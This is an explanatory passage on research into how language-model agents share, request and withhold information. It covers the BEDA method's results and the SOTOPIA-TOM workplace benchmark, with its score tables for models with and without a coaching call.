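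In a cooperative game, two agents each had a list of friends and had to find the friend they had in common. BEDA raised GPT-4's success rate from 75.0% to 82.5%, while giving the model all the estimated beliefs without selecting among them raised it only to 76.0%. GPT-3.5 gained more, from 10.7% to 41.1%, but prompting it to reason step by step without BEDA reached 32.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, BEDA did slightly worse than the model alone. The researchers attribute BEDA's success in this game partly to the exchange of new information, which the definition of an alignment act seems to exclude.

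BEDA's agents had one listener at a time. With several listeners, the value of a message depends on who receives it. Suppose the sender gains 5 if a manager learns a fact but loses 20 if the finance department does. Announcing the fact to everyone is worth 5 − 20 = −15, while telling only the manager is worth 5. If there is a 10% chance that the manager will pass it on to finance, the private message is worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3. It stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches 25%.

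*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle this kind of choice. Its 160 workplace scenarios each involve three to five agents, who can send public or private messages. In one, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the human resources officer must not reveal that one employee is on protected leave. Because each agent is given a list of facts it may share and another of facts it must keep secret, the benchmark measures whether agents can carry out a sharing policy, not whether they can work out a good one.

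A GPT-5.2 model scores each conversation on whether agents shared what they should with the right recipients, asked the right colleagues for what they needed, obtained it quickly and kept secrets. The overall score is a geometric mean, so an agent cannot make up for a total failure in one area by doing well in the others. In one condition, each agent received advice before every turn from a "coach", a separate call to the same model that analyzed what the other agents knew and wanted. These are the results without and with the coach:

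| Model | Sharing | Privacy violations | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44, 0.52 | 9.2%, 1.9% | 0.15, 0.32 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.61, 0.67 | 24.3%, 6.7% | 0.38, 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.54, 0.56 | 1.5%, 0.7% | 0.24, 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75, 0.78 | 8.1%, 5.5% | 0.53, 0.62 |

With the coach, all four models shared more of the information they should and leaked less private information, so better sharing doesn't have to reduce privacy. But a low violation rate is not enough by itself. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of the four but a poor overall score, partly because its agents were slow to obtain the facts they needed and sometimes sent messages to the wrong recipients.

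A second method had each agent keep a running record of what the others knew, wanted and still needed. It had the best overall score with five of the six models tested, including GPT-4o, where it scored 0.40. It also reduced the share of conversations in which no one learned anything they needed, from 15.5% to 4.7%.

Asking for information was the weakest skill for almost every model. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 across all models and methods, and even GPT-5 reached only 0.29. The agents had explicit lists of what they could share, but they had to work out from a general objective what to ask and whom. They also rarely returned to a question. Conversations averaged about 18 rounds, but the agents got nearly all their information in the first four.
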